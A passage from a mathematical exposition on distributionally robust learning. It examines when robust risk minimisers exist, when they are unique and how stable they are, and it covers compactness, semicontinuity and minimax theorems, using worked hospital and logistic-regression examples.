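When the ambiguity set is not tight, the opponent can move probability outside any compact set, but this does not by itself let the opponent increase the expected loss. Under the 0–1 loss, for example, a single misclassified example has the largest possible loss, so the opponent can attain the supremum by moving the probability there.

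### A minimum at infinity

The modeller's problem can have no solution even when the opponent's is trivial. Let two environments have risks R_1(θ) = e^(−θ) and R_2(θ) = 2e^(−θ), where θ can be any real number. With p = (0.5, 0.5) and r = 0.3, the worst-case weights are (0.2, 0.8) for every θ, and the robust risk is 1.8e^(−θ). Its infimum is 0, but it is positive for every θ, so no θ attains the infimum. Both risks are smooth and convex, so these properties do not guarantee a minimum.

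*The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022) addresses the same obstacle, which arises with the exponential loss when the label is certain, by allowing model outputs of +∞ and −∞. A minimiser then exists, but it is not a model with finite parameters.

Logistic regression is the most common practical case. Its loss on an example with features x and label y = ±1 is ln(1 + exp(−y βᵀx)), where β is the vector of coefficients. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some β classifies every training example correctly. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (Freund, Grigas and Mazumder, 2018) explains that multiplying this β by ever larger numbers drives the loss to 0, while every finite β has positive loss.

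For an example in the robust problem, let hospital 1 have a healthy patient at x = −2 and a sick one at x = 2, and let hospital 2 have a healthy patient at x = −1 and a sick one at x = 1. The risks are ln(1 + e^(−2β)) and ln(1 + e^(−β)). With p = (0.5, 0.5) and r = 0.3, the robust risk is about 0.276 at β = 1, 0.0054 at β = 5 and 0.00004 at β = 10. It keeps falling toward 0 as β grows but never reaches it, so no β is best. Now replace hospital 2's patients with four patients at x = 1, three sick and one healthy. A large β now gives a large loss on the healthy patient, and the robust risk has a unique minimum of about 0.467 near β = 1.3.

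The exact condition is slightly stronger than the absence of a perfect separator. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) states the classical result that a minimiser exists if and only if every non-zero β puts at least one example strictly on the right side and at least one strictly on the wrong side. Two sick patients, one at x = 0 and one at x = 1, do not meet this condition. The first patient's loss is ln 2 for every β, while the second's falls towards 0 as β increases, so the average loss approaches 0.347 without reaching it.

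Even when a minimiser exists, it may be very large. If a share e of the patients at x = 1 is healthy and the rest are sick, the ordinary logistic solution for that hospital alone is β = ln((1 − e)/e). This is 1.1 for e = 0.25 and 4.6 for e = 0.01, and it grows without bound as e goes to 0. Freund and colleagues prove more generally that the size of the solution is at most ln 2 divided by a measure of how far the data are from being separable.

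How often this happens depends on the number of parameters. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves that if a logistic model generates the labels and the number of features is fixed, the probability that the data are separable falls exponentially with the sample size. But if a linear model has more parameters than training examples and the feature vectors are linearly independent, it can fit any labels, so the data are always separable.

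In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) analyze training in that case. Their theorem covers linear models trained by gradient descent with small steps, under any method whose weight on each example converges to a positive limit. Under the logistic loss, the training loss goes to 0 and the parameters diverge, but their direction converges to that of the classifier with the largest margin, whatever the weights are. If robust training satisfies these conditions, it ends with the same decision boundary as average-risk training, because there is no finite solution that could depend on the opponent's weights.

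### A jump inside a bounded parameter set

A discontinuous loss can leave the problem without a solution even when θ is confined to a closed, bounded interval. Suppose half the population is healthy and has a test reading of exactly x = 0, while the other half is sick with readings uniform on (0, 1]. A classifier predicts "sick" if x ≥ θ, with θ between 0 and 1. For θ > 0, it misclassifies only the sick patients with readings below θ, so its error rate is θ/2, which approaches 0 as θ does. At θ = 0, however, it predicts "sick" for everyone and its error rate is 1/2, so no θ attains the infimum of 0.

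This happens because the error rate is not lower semicontinuous. Its value at the limit point θ = 0 is 0.5, which is above its limiting value of 0. Adding environments does not fix this. Suppose hospital 1 has this population and hospital 2 has the same kinds of patient, but only 20% are healthy. With equal reference weights and r = 0.3, the robust risk is 0.74θ for θ > 0 and 0.44 at θ = 0, so its infimum of 0 is not attained. A data-level ball around hospital 1's population with r = 0.1 gives a robust risk of 0.1 + θ/2 for θ > 0 and 0.6 at θ = 0, so its infimum of 0.1 is not attained either.

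The size of the jump is linked to the probability on the decision boundary. *Convex Risk Minimization and Conditional Probability Estimation* (2015) studies sequences of models whose predicted probabilities converge while their error rates do not. It shows that the gap is at most the probability of the inputs to which the limiting model gives even odds, and that it can be that large. In the example, half the population is at the boundary x = 0, and the jump is one half. Changing the rule to "sick if x > θ" puts those patients on the correct side and makes θ = 0 a solution.

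This failure does not appear in a finite training sample. If the smallest reading among the sick patients is 0.09, every θ with 0 < θ ≤ 0.09 has zero training error, so the sample problem has many solutions. With more data, that range shrinks towards 0, where the population error jumps.

### Several solutions, and solutions that jump

Uniqueness often fails when different parameters make the same predictions on the training data. For logistic regression, *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (2019) notes that a minimiser, if there is one, is unique exactly when the feature vectors span the whole space. If two columns record the same measurement, no minimiser is unique, because only the sum of their coefficients affects the predictions.

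Having more than one solution matters when the tied solutions differ on new data. Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits under squared loss. Such a model can fit the six images exactly in infinitely many ways, and each exact fit has zero risk under every reweighting. Average-risk training, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same exact fit. Their theory explains this result by showing that the starting point and the images determine the limit, regardless of the weights.

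Near a tie, the solution can also jump. Let θ lie in [−1, 1] and let two hospitals have error rates

R_1(θ) = 0.3 + 0.1θ and R_2(θ) = 0.3 − 0.1θ.

With reference weights (p_1, 1 − p_1) and r = 0.05, the robust risk is the average plus r times the range:

0.3 + 0.1(2p_1 − 1)θ + 0.01|θ|.

For p_1 = 0.54, the unique solution is θ = 0, with an error rate of 0.3 in both hospitals. For p_1 = 0.56, it is θ = −1, with error rates of 0.2 in hospital 1 and 0.4 in hospital 2. At p_1 = 0.55, every θ from −1 to 0 is a solution. Raising the reference weight p_1 from 0.54 to 0.56 therefore increases hospital 2's error rate by a third, while the optimal robust risk changes only from 0.300 to 0.298. The opponent's worst-case weights can also jump when two risks tie, as in the earlier example with four environments.

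Mémoli, Vose and Williamson (2024), in *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems*, prove a stability result for ordinary risk that fits this pattern. They define a distance between learning problems that covers changes to the data distribution, the loss and the set of predictors together, and show that the lowest achievable risks of two problems differ by no more than the distance between them. The predictor that achieves the lowest risk may still change abruptly.

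### What finitely many environments rule out

With a finite list of environments and finite risks R_i(θ), the opponent always has a worst-case weighting, because the ball of weightings is closed and bounded. This holds even if the examples inside each environment are unbounded, because the opponent cannot alter those distributions. But if outcomes in one hospital have infinite variance, its squared-loss risk is infinite for every constant prediction, and the robust risk is again infinite as soon as the opponent can give that hospital any weight.

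A finite list also keeps the optimal value stable when the risks are error rates. For a fixed θ, some optimal τ in the dual formula for V(r) lies between the smallest and largest risk. The quantities max(R_i − τ, 0) then differ by at most 1, so replacing p by p′ changes the robust risk by at most TV(p, p′). The robust risk also has slope at most 1 in r. Since these bounds hold for every θ, replacing p by p′ and r by r′ changes the infimum over θ by at most TV(p, p′) + |r − r′|.

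None of this guarantees that a best θ exists or that it is stable. The minimum at infinity, the jump at θ = 0 and the solution that swings from 0 to −1 all arose with only two environments. Ruling out the first two problems requires conditions on the parameter set and on how the risks vary with θ. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, assume a compact parameter set and a continuous loss. Those conditions do not prevent the third problem, which occurred on a closed interval with linear risks.

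## Compactness and continuity conditions that guarantee a solution

By Weierstrass's extreme value theorem, a continuous real-valued function on a non-empty compact set has both a minimum and a maximum. Existence proofs for the robust problem apply this theorem separately to the opponent's maximum over the ambiguity set and to the modeller's minimum over θ. The modeller's minimum requires fewer assumptions.

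### Finitely many environments

With m environments, the environment-level ball is the set of weightings q with q_i ≥ 0, Σ_i q_i = 1 and Σ_i |q_i − p_i| ≤ 2r. This set is bounded and defined by finitely many linear inequalities, so it is a compact polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners (vertices). For each θ, the weighted risk is linear in q, so if the environments' risks are finite, it reaches its maximum at a vertex. The vertices are the same for every θ.

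When r is no larger than the smallest reference weight, each vertex comes from moving weight r from one environment to another, so m environments give m(m − 1) vertices. For the three hospitals with p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and r = 0.1, the six vertices are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Model A, with error rates of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, has its highest risk, 0.22, at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

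The robust risk is thus the largest of finitely many functions of θ, one per vertex. If every R_i is continuous, so is each of these functions, and so is their maximum. If the parameter set is also compact, Weierstrass's theorem gives a θ that minimises the robust risk. The argument does not require convexity, and it does not restrict how the loss varies with the data as long as the risks are continuous in θ. The dominated convergence theorem guarantees that continuity if the loss is continuous in θ and is bounded for all θ by a single function of the data with finite expectation in each environment.

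Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026), in *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, also rely on a compact parameter set. They tune the step sizes of optimisation algorithms against the worst distribution of problems in a ball around the training problems. Each step size must lie in a closed, bounded interval, and they prove that a best setting exists. Their gradient method may not find it, because the objective is generally not convex and the method may stop at a local minimum.

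### Growth in place of a compact parameter set

Regression coefficients and network weights usually have no natural bounds. A regulariser, a penalty on large parameters, can replace a compact parameter set if it makes the objective grow without bound in every direction.

Take the earlier pair of risks e^(−θ) and 2e^(−θ), whose robust risk 1.8e^(−θ) has its infimum at infinity. Adding 0.1θ² gives the objective

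1.8e^(−θ) + 0.1θ².

At θ = 0 this equals 1.8. When |θ| > 4.25, the penalty alone exceeds 1.8, so any minimiser must lie in the compact interval [−4.25, 4.25], where Weierstrass's theorem guarantees that one exists. The minimiser is θ ≈ 1.68, with a value of about 0.618. With a penalty of 0.001θ² instead, the minimiser moves to about 5.16, and it goes to infinity as the penalty vanishes.

A minimiser exists if the objective is continuous and, for some number c, the set of parameters with objective at most c is non-empty and bounded. Some datasets meet these conditions without a regulariser. In the logistic example with three sick patients and one healthy one at the same reading, the robust risk grows as the coefficient moves towards either extreme, because any extreme coefficient assigns a very low probability to some patient's true label. *Distributionally robust decision-making under ambiguity*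 (2026), a case study of water management, uses the same kind of argument for two decision variables that can take any non-negative value. It proves that every minimising pair lies in some compact set, then uses convexity and lower semicontinuity to show that the minimum exists.

### Lower semicontinuity is enough for the modeller

If the parameter set is compact and the robust risk is lower semicontinuous, then some parameter minimizes the robust risk. To prove this, let θ_1, θ_2, … be parameters whose robust risks approach the infimum. By compactness, a subsequence converges to some θ* in the set. By lower semicontinuity, the robust risk of θ* is no higher than the limit of the risks along the subsequence, which is the infimum, so θ* attains it. Without lower semicontinuity, the robust risk could jump upward at θ*, and the infimum might not be attained.

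It is usually easier to check the loss than the robust risk. Suppose that the loss is non-negative and, for each fixed example, lower semicontinuous in θ. Fatou's lemma states that, for non-negative functions, the expectation of the lower limit is at most the lower limit of the expectations. For any distribution D and any sequence θ_n that converges to θ,

E_D ℓ(θ) ≤ E_D [lim inf ℓ(θ_n)] ≤ lim inf E_D ℓ(θ_n).

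The first inequality is the semicontinuity of the loss, and the second is Fatou's lemma. The risk under D is therefore lower semicontinuous too. Now let D range over an ambiguity set 𝒟. For each D in it,

E_D ℓ(θ) ≤ lim inf E_D ℓ(θ_n) ≤ lim inf [ sup over D′ ∈ 𝒟 of E_{D′} ℓ(θ_n) ].

The right-hand side does not depend on D, so it also bounds the supremum of the left-hand side over D. The robust risk is therefore lower semicontinuous, so it has a minimiser on a compact parameter set.

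This proof assumes nothing about the ambiguity set, which need not be closed, convex or tight. It also doesn't require a worst-case distribution, so a solution can exist even when no worst-case mixture does, as with the loss θ² + z/(1 + z). The theorem allows the robust risk to be infinite. If it is infinite for every θ, then every θ is trivially a minimiser, so a useful existence result must also assume that at least one θ has a finite robust risk. The non-negativity assumption can be replaced by any constant lower bound. For example, if a loss never falls below −5, adding 5 makes it non-negative without changing how models compare.

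The threshold classifier that predicted "sick" for x ≥ θ had no best threshold because its loss violates the semicontinuity assumption. A healthy patient with reading 0 gives a loss of 1 at θ = 0 and a loss of 0 at every θ > 0. If a reading exactly at the threshold instead counts as correct for either diagnosis, a healthy patient adds to the error only when x > θ, and a sick one only when x < θ. For a fixed x, each condition holds on an open set of thresholds, so the loss is lower semicontinuous in θ. A best threshold in [0, 1] then exists for every population and every ambiguity set. No real rule can give both diagnoses at one reading, so this scoring can understate the error, but only if healthy and sick patients both have positive probability at exactly the threshold.

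### When a worst-case distribution exists

The existence of the opponent's maximum is harder to prove when the ambiguity set contains distributions over infinitely many examples or environments. By Prokhorov's theorem, the set is weakly compact if it is weakly closed and tight.

A data-level TV ball is weakly closed whenever the set Z of possible examples is closed, even if Z is unbounded. The proof uses a formula from Kuhn and colleagues, in which TV(Q, P) is the supremum of E_Q f − E_P f over measurable functions f with values between −½ and ½. By Lusin's theorem, a measurable function agrees with a continuous one outside a set of arbitrarily small probability, so restricting f to continuous functions leaves the supremum unchanged. Let distributions Q_n in the ball converge weakly to Q. For each continuous f, the difference E_{Q_n} f − E_P f is at most r and converges to E_Q f − E_P f,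 so this limit is also at most r. Taking the supremum over f gives TV(Q, P) ≤ r, so Q belongs to the ball.

TV balls on unbounded data are not tight. If Z is compact, the ball is tight because every distribution puts all its probability on Z. The ball is then also weakly compact. Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, proves this for a wide class of distances that includes all f-divergences, and applies it to sequential decisions. With weakly compact balls, bounded continuous costs and compact sets of actions that vary continuously with the state, Ramani can replace the infimum over actions with a minimum.

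To guarantee a worst-case distribution, we also need the expected loss not to drop in the limit as distributions converge. Kuhn and colleagues prove that if a loss is upper semicontinuous in the example and bounded above, its expectation is upper semicontinuous under weak convergence. On a compact Z, every real-valued upper semicontinuous loss is bounded above. The argument for θ*, with the inequalities reversed, then shows that some distribution in the ball attains the supremum. The modeller therefore needs a loss that does not jump up in the limit as θ converges, whereas the opponent needs one that does not jump down as the example converges.

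The same theorem covers infinitely many environments if environments take the place of examples. Suppose we index a continuum of hospitals by average patient age, from 20 to 90, and a model's risk varies continuously with this age. The index set is compact, so a worst-case weighting exists for every radius.

For TV balls, however, compactness is sufficient but not necessary. If the loss is non-negative with finite supremum M and 0 < r < 1, the unrestricted data-level ball has a worst-case distribution exactly when some possible example has loss M. If one does, the greedy rule produces a worst case. If every example has a loss below M, each unit of added probability contributes less than M, so any distribution that adds probability falls short of the supremum. The only distribution that adds none is the reference, which the opponent can improve on. Chen and colleagues prove the matching result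 for pure contamination. Under a squared loss capped at 100, for example, any outcome at least 10 away from the prediction has the largest loss, so a worst case exists even though the outcomes range over the whole real line.

### Choosing a notion of convergence

Other notions of convergence can be used instead of weak convergence. Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and Kasaei (2022) point out in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Minimax Excess Risk* that a stricter notion makes more functions continuous but fewer sets compact.

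Convergence in TV distance is stronger than weak convergence, and it makes the expectation of every bounded measurable loss continuous in the distribution, even if the loss itself is discontinuous. But a data-level ball of radius r around the uniform distribution P on [0, 1] is no longer compact. The ball contains every distribution (1 − r)P + r δ_z, where δ_z puts all its probability on the point z, and any two of these with different z are at distance r from each other. A sequence of them with distinct z therefore has no convergent subsequence.

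Smaller families can be compact in total-variation distance. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove this for families of densities whose parameters lie in a compact set, if the densities vary continuously with the parameters and a single integrable function bounds all the differences between them. Normal distributions with mean zero qualify if their covariance matrices are bounded above and bounded away from singularity.

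The mixtures of finitely many fixed environments also form a compact family. Two weightings at distance s give data distributions at distance at most s, so the mixture depends continuously on its weights. The set of weights is a compact polytope, and the image of a compact set under a continuous map is compact.

### How the optimum responds to the radius and the reference weights

A modeller estimates the reference weights and chooses the radius, so it matters whether small changes in them can alter the result. Claude Berge's maximum theorem (1959) gives a qualitative answer. Suppose f(t, q) is jointly continuous in t and q, and q must lie in a non-empty compact set U(t) that varies continuously with t. Then the maximum over q is continuous in t, and the set of maximisers is upper hemicontinuous. For compact sets, this means that if t_k converges to t, any sequence of points chosen from the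 sets at t_k has a limit point in the set at t. U(t) varies continuously if it is both upper and lower hemicontinuous. Lower hemicontinuity means that every point of U(t) is a limit of points from the sets at some subsequence of the t_k.

In the environment-level problem, t consists of θ, p and r, the set U(t) is the ball, and f is the mixture risk. If each R_i is continuous, the theorem implies that the robust risk is continuous in θ, p and r. If the parameter set is also compact, applying the theorem again to the minimum over θ shows that the optimal value is continuous in p and r and that the solution set is upper hemicontinuous. Therefore, as perturbed values of p and r converge to the original ones, any limit point of the corresponding solutions solves the original problem. The jump from θ = 0 to θ = −1 in the two-hospital example is consistent with this because both values are solutions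 at the critical weight.

Berge's theorem also implies that the robust risk over a fixed data-level ball is continuous in θ if Z is compact and the loss is jointly continuous in θ and the example.

The earlier stability bound for error rates extends to other bounded risks, with a more direct proof. Suppose that every R_i(θ) lies between 0 and M. If p changes to p′ and r to r′, the optimal value changes by at most

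M × (|r − r′| + TV(p, p′)).

To prove this, take any q in the old ball. By the triangle inequality, its distance from p′ is at most r + TV(p, p′). If q lies in the new ball, let q′ = q. Otherwise, go from q along the straight line towards p′ and let q′ be the point at distance r′ from p′. This point is a weighted average of q and p′, so it is a valid weighting, and it lies in the new ball. The distance travelled is

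TV(q, q′) = TV(q, p′) − r′ ≤ r − r′ + TV(p, p′).

The risk under q exceeds the risk under q′ by at most M times this distance, by the bound on a change of mixture, so the old robust risk is at most the new one plus M × (|r − r′| + TV(p, p′)). Swapping the two balls gives the same bound in the other direction. Both bounds hold for every θ, so they also hold for the infimum over θ. The proof doesn't use compactness or continuity, so the optimal value is stable even if no solution exists.

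In the four-environment example, with p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and risks (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9), the robust risk at r = 0.15 is 0.41. If the reference weights change to (0.35, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15) and the radius to 0.2, the robust risk rises by 0.08 to 0.49. Both changes have size 0.05, so the bound on the difference is 0.10 for error rates, where M = 1. Replacing M with the actual range of the risks, 0.8, lowers the bound to 0.08, which equals the observed increase. By the small-radius formula in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the robust risk is the mean plus the radius times the range, so no smaller constant would work for changes in r.

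Tsang and Shehadeh (2024) give the general form of this result in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*. The optimal value changes by at most the Hausdorff distance between the two ambiguity sets, which is the farthest that any member of either set lies from the other set. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in expected loss over all decisions. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) has a counterpart for Wasserstein balls, where distance depends on how far probability has to move. Its proof also interpolates, but it moves outcomes instead of mixing probabilities and uses Lipschitz constants in place of M.

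This difference matters when the centre of the ball comes from a sample. The bound for total variation also holds for data-level balls if the loss lies between 0 and M. But an empirical distribution of continuous measurements is at TV distance 1 from the true distribution at any sample size, so the bound is no better than M. Environment shares are easier to estimate. With 1,000 patients sampled at random from the three-hospital population, the estimated shares are on average about 0.017 from the true ones, which moves the optimal robust error rate by at most about 1.7 percentage points on average.

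### How far the solutions can move

A stable value does not imply a stable θ. Tsang and Shehadeh add a growth condition that controls the solutions. Let H be the largest change in the robust risk at any θ, and suppose that the original robust risk exceeds its minimum by at least τd² at distance d from the original solutions. If θ′ solves the altered problem, its original robust risk is at most 2H above the original minimum, since the robust risk of θ′ and the optimal value can each have changed by H. Hence τd² ≤ 2H, and θ′ lies within √(2H/τ) of an original solution. (Their stated bound has a 3 in place of the 2, but their proof supports the 2.)

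Suppose two hospitals have mean outcomes 0 and 1 and equal variances, and the model predicts a constant θ between 0 and 1 under squared loss. With p = (0.5, 0.5) and r = 0.1, the solution is θ = 0.5, and τ = 1 satisfies the growth condition. Changing p to (0.7, 0.3) gives H ≤ 0.2, so the solution can move by at most 0.63, though it actually moves by only 0.1, to θ = 0.4. The bound can be useless when the robust risk grows slowly. In the example where the solution jumps from 0 to −1, the largest possible τ at p_1 = 0.54 is 0.002. Raising p_1 to 0.56 gives H = 0.004 and a bound of 2, which is the whole width of the parameter interval.

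### Uniqueness from strict convexity

If every R_i is strictly convex in θ and the parameter set is convex, the environment-level problem has at most one solution. Let θ and θ′ be different parameters, and let q* be a worst-case weighting for their midpoint, so that the robust risk at the midpoint is the risk under q*. By strict convexity, this is less than the average of the risks of θ and θ′ under q*, which is at most the average of their robust risks. The robust risk is therefore strictly convex, so it cannot have two minimisers, because their midpoint would have a lower robust risk than either.

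If p_1 > r, the opponent cannot remove all the weight from environment 1, so it is enough for R_1 to be strictly convex and the other risks to be convex.

The proof uses a worst-case weighting, and without one the solution may not be unique. For example, let environment n have risk 1 − (1 − θ²)/n for n = 1, 2, 3, …, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the opponent choose any weighting. Each risk is strictly convex, but their supremum is 1 for every θ, so every θ is a solution. A quadratic regulariser λ|θ|² with λ > 0 avoids this problem. It is the same in every environment, so adding it to each risk adds it to the robust risk, which becomes strictly convex if it was already convex. If the loss is also non-negative and lower semicontinuous in θ, the parameter set is closed, and some θ has a finite robust risk, then the regularised problem has exactly one solution.

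Neural networks lie outside these results, since their risks are not convex in the weights and many different weights give the same predictions.

### Repairs for unbounded data

When the data and the loss are both unbounded, a data-level TV ball of any positive radius can make every robust risk infinite. The available fixes restrict the loss, the examples or the distributions, and each changes what the robust criterion measures.

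Capping the loss at M makes the robust risk finite and, as with the capped squared loss, can also ensure that a worst-case distribution exists. But if every model has some possible example on which its loss reaches the cap, the term rM in the formula for the robust risk is the same for all models, so their ranking depends only on their CVaR. Capping a convex loss also usually makes it nonconvex.

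Restricting the examples to a known range keeps the largest loss finite without flattening the loss inside the range, but the solution may then depend strongly on the endpoints. Suppose that blood pressure has mean 120 under the reference distribution, that the model predicts a constant θ under squared loss, and that the opponent may only add contamination, with a share of 0.05. If readings must lie between 40 and 250, the robust prediction is 0.95 × 120 + 0.05 × 250 = 126.5. Raising the upper limit to 300 moves it to 129 with no change in the data.

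Chen and colleagues let the data determine the range. Their bulk-calibrated method splits the sample in two. One part defines a score for how unusual an example is, such as its covariance-adjusted distance from the mean. The other part, m held-out examples, sets a threshold on this score, and the examples below the threshold form the bulk set. To hold at least 1 − γ of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, the threshold must exceed the scores of a share 1 − γ + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) of the held-out examples. The square root is a margin for sampling error. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043, so a bulk set meant to hold 90% of the probability must cover about 94.3% of the held-out examples. The method cannot certify a tail smaller than 4.3% with that sample, and it needs about 18,400 held-out examples to certify a 1% tail.

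The opponent may then only add contamination, and only inside the bulk set. The earlier contamination formula applies, with both the reference risk and the largest loss taken within the bulk set. If this set is a closed ellipsoid or box, a continuous loss attains a finite maximum on it, so a worst case exists. Chen and colleagues need a moment condition to bound the separate contribution from the tail outside the set. In their tests on heavy-tailed inventory problems, house prices in new regions and comments from different demographic groups, the method outperformed standard robust baselines out of sample.

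One can instead change the ambiguity set by using a different divergence. KL and χ² balls are weakly compact even on unbounded data, because the opponent cannot make very rare events common. For any ε > 0, there is a compact set with so little reference probability outside it that every distribution in the ball puts at most ε there. The balls are therefore tight, and they are also weakly closed.

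The robust risk can be infinite even when the ambiguity set is weakly compact. Suppose that under the reference distribution the outcome y is symmetric around 0, with P(|y| > K) = e^(−K) for every K > 0. Let the prediction be 0, and take a KL ball of radius δ under squared loss. For any K ≥ δ, the opponent can mix a share δ/K of the conditional distribution of y given |y| > K into the reference. By convexity, the KL divergence of the mixture is at most (δ/K) × K = δ, but the expected loss is at least (δ/K) × K² = δK, which grows without limit as K increases. Over a χ² ball, the robust risk in this example is finite, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the increase in expected loss to the square root of the product of the ball's radius and the variance of the loss under the reference. Here the loss has mean 2 and variance 20, so with a radius of 0.04 the robust risk is at most about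 2.89. Neither ball protects against kinds of outcomes that have probability zero under the reference.

A modeller can keep the TV ball and add a bound on moments. Kuhn and colleagues show that the distributions with E|z|^k ≤ C form a weakly compact set for any positive k and C. A TV ball is weakly closed, so its intersection with this set is also weakly compact. If the loss is continuous and grows more slowly than |z|^k, its expectation is weakly continuous on the intersection, so a worst-case distribution exists.

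In *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control*, Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate (2026) prove weak compactness for a family of transport-based balls that adds an entropy penalty to the transport cost. They want compactness for worst-case distributions and for minimax theorems, which concern whether the order of the two players matters.

The table lists the main assumptions with the failures that they remove.

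| Assumption | What it secures | Failure it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many environments with finite risks | A worst-case weighting at a vertex of the ball | A worst case that recedes along an infinite list of environments |
| Compact parameter set, or an objective that grows without bound | A limit point for parameters that approach the optimum | A minimum at infinity |
| Non-negative loss, lower semicontinuous in θ | Lower semicontinuous robust risk for any ambiguity set | An upward jump at the would-be solution |
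| Finite robust risk for at least one θ | A finite optimal value | Every model tied at infinity |
| Compact set of examples, loss upper semicontinuous in the example, unrestricted TV ball | A worst-case distribution | Probability that escapes to infinity |
| Some example with the largest possible loss, unrestricted TV ball | A worst-case distribution, even with unbounded data | A supremum that the opponent approaches but never reaches |
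| Risks between 0 and M | A change in optimal value of at most M times the changes in radius and reference weights | Jumps in the optimal value |
| Robust risk that grows by at least τd² away from its solutions | Solutions that move by at most √(2H/τ) | Large moves of the solution after small changes, if τ is not too small |
| Strictly convex risks with a worst-case weighting, or convex risks with a quadratic regulariser | At most one solution | Ties between different parameters |

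## When the robust model also minimises one fixed mixture

If ordinary training on some fixed weighting of the environments produced the robust model, a modeller could reweight the data once and train as usual. Whether such a weighting exists depends mainly on convexity.

### Solutions and saddle points

Write L(θ, q) = Σ_i q_i R_i(θ) for the risk under the weighting q, and U for the ambiguity set. A solution θ* only has to minimise the robust risk. A saddle point is a pair (θ*, q*) with

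L(θ*, q) ≤ L(θ*, q*) ≤ L(θ, q*) for every θ and every q in U.

The left inequality means that q* is a worst case for θ*, and the right one means that θ* minimises the risk under the fixed mixture q*.

If the opponent must choose q before seeing θ, the outcome is the max–min value, sup over q of inf over θ of L(θ, q). This never exceeds the min–max value, inf over θ of sup over q of L(θ, q), because choosing second is never a disadvantage. A saddle point exists exactly when the two values are equal, some q attains the max–min value, and some θ attains the min–max value. Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023) point out in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* that equal values are not enough. For example, with the risks e^(−θ) and 2e^(−θ), both values are 0 but no θ attains the infimum.

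The minimax problem for the two hospitals with mean outcomes 0 and 1 and equal variances has a saddle point. With squared loss, p = (0.7, 0.3) and r = 0.1, the robust prediction is θ = 0.4. Hospital 2 has the higher risk there, so the worst-case weights are (0.6, 0.4), which give a mean outcome of 0.4. Robust training therefore gives the same prediction as ordinary training with hospital 2's share raised from 30% to 40%.

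Statisticians call the saddle-point distribution least favourable. It can differ from other worst-case distributions for θ*. Shafiee's group computed both kinds in an image-classification experiment. Images from a worst case for the robust classifier could fool only the algorithm, while images from the least favourable distribution could also fool a person.

### Sion's theorem and the convex case

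John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two values agree when both players choose from finite-dimensional simplices and the payoff is linear in each choice. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, extended this to any two convex sets, at least one of them compact. The payoff must be quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in the maximiser's choice, and quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in the minimiser's. (A function is quasi-convex if the points where it is at most c form a convex set, for every c.)

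Sion also shows that the minimax equality can fail without semicontinuity. Suppose both players choose numbers in [0, 1]. The minimiser's loss is 0 if it chooses 0 and the maximiser's number is below ½, or if it chooses 1 and the maximiser's number is at least ½. Otherwise the loss is 1. The minimiser can always get a loss of 0 by choosing second, but if it chooses first, the maximiser can force a loss of 1. The loss satisfies every condition except upper semicontinuity in the maximiser's number, which fails at ½.

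The robust problem is easier because L is linear in q. For such payoffs, a theorem of Kneser and Fan, also given in Sion's paper, requires compactness and semicontinuity only on the opponent's side. The minimax and maximin values are therefore equal when there are finitely many environments, the weightings form a closed ball, and the risks are finite and convex on a convex parameter set.

Convexity lets the modeller hedge with a single model, because the average of two parameter vectors has a risk no higher than the average of their two risks in every environment. Without convexity, the averaged parameters may do worse than both.

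Sagawa and colleagues use the equality of values to answer the question about reweighting. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the loss is continuous and convex in θ, and that the parameter set and the ambiguity set 𝒟 are convex and compact. Under these assumptions, if θ* minimises the robust risk, it also minimises the ordinary risk under some distribution D* in 𝒟.

For the proof, let L(θ, D) be the expected loss under D, and let g(D) be its infimum over θ. If L is upper semicontinuous in D, so is g, since it is an infimum of such functions. It therefore attains its maximum over the compact set 𝒟 at some D*. Sion's theorem supplies the first equality in

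g(D*) = sup over D of L(θ*, D) ≥ L(θ*, D*) ≥ g(D*).

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. In particular, L(θ*, D*) = g(D*), so θ* minimises the risk under D*.

The proof needs upper semicontinuity in D, which the proposition's stated assumptions do not guarantee. Suppose θ and z both lie in [0, 1], the loss is 1 − zθ for z > 0 and 1 − θ at z = 0, and 𝒟 contains every distribution on [0, 1]. This set is weakly compact, and the loss is linear in θ. The robust risk is 1 for every θ, because the loss approaches 1 as z decreases to 0, so θ = 0 is a solution. But under every distribution in 𝒟, θ = 1 has a strictly lower risk than any other θ. This problem cannot arise with finitely many environments, because L is linear in the weights.

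Even when D* exists, ordinary training on it may return a model other than the robust one. Suppose the two hospitals have error rates 0.3 + 0.1θ and 0.3 − 0.1θ for θ in [−1, 1], with equal reference weights and r = 0.3. The only robust solution is θ = 0, and the saddle-point weights are (0.5, 0.5). Under those weights every θ has risk 0.3, so training could return θ = 1, whose robust risk is 0.36. Such ties cannot occur if the risk under D* is strictly convex. Finding D* still requires solving the dual of the robust problem, as Sagawa and colleagues note, so reweighting is no easier than robust training.

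### Without convexity: a stationary point

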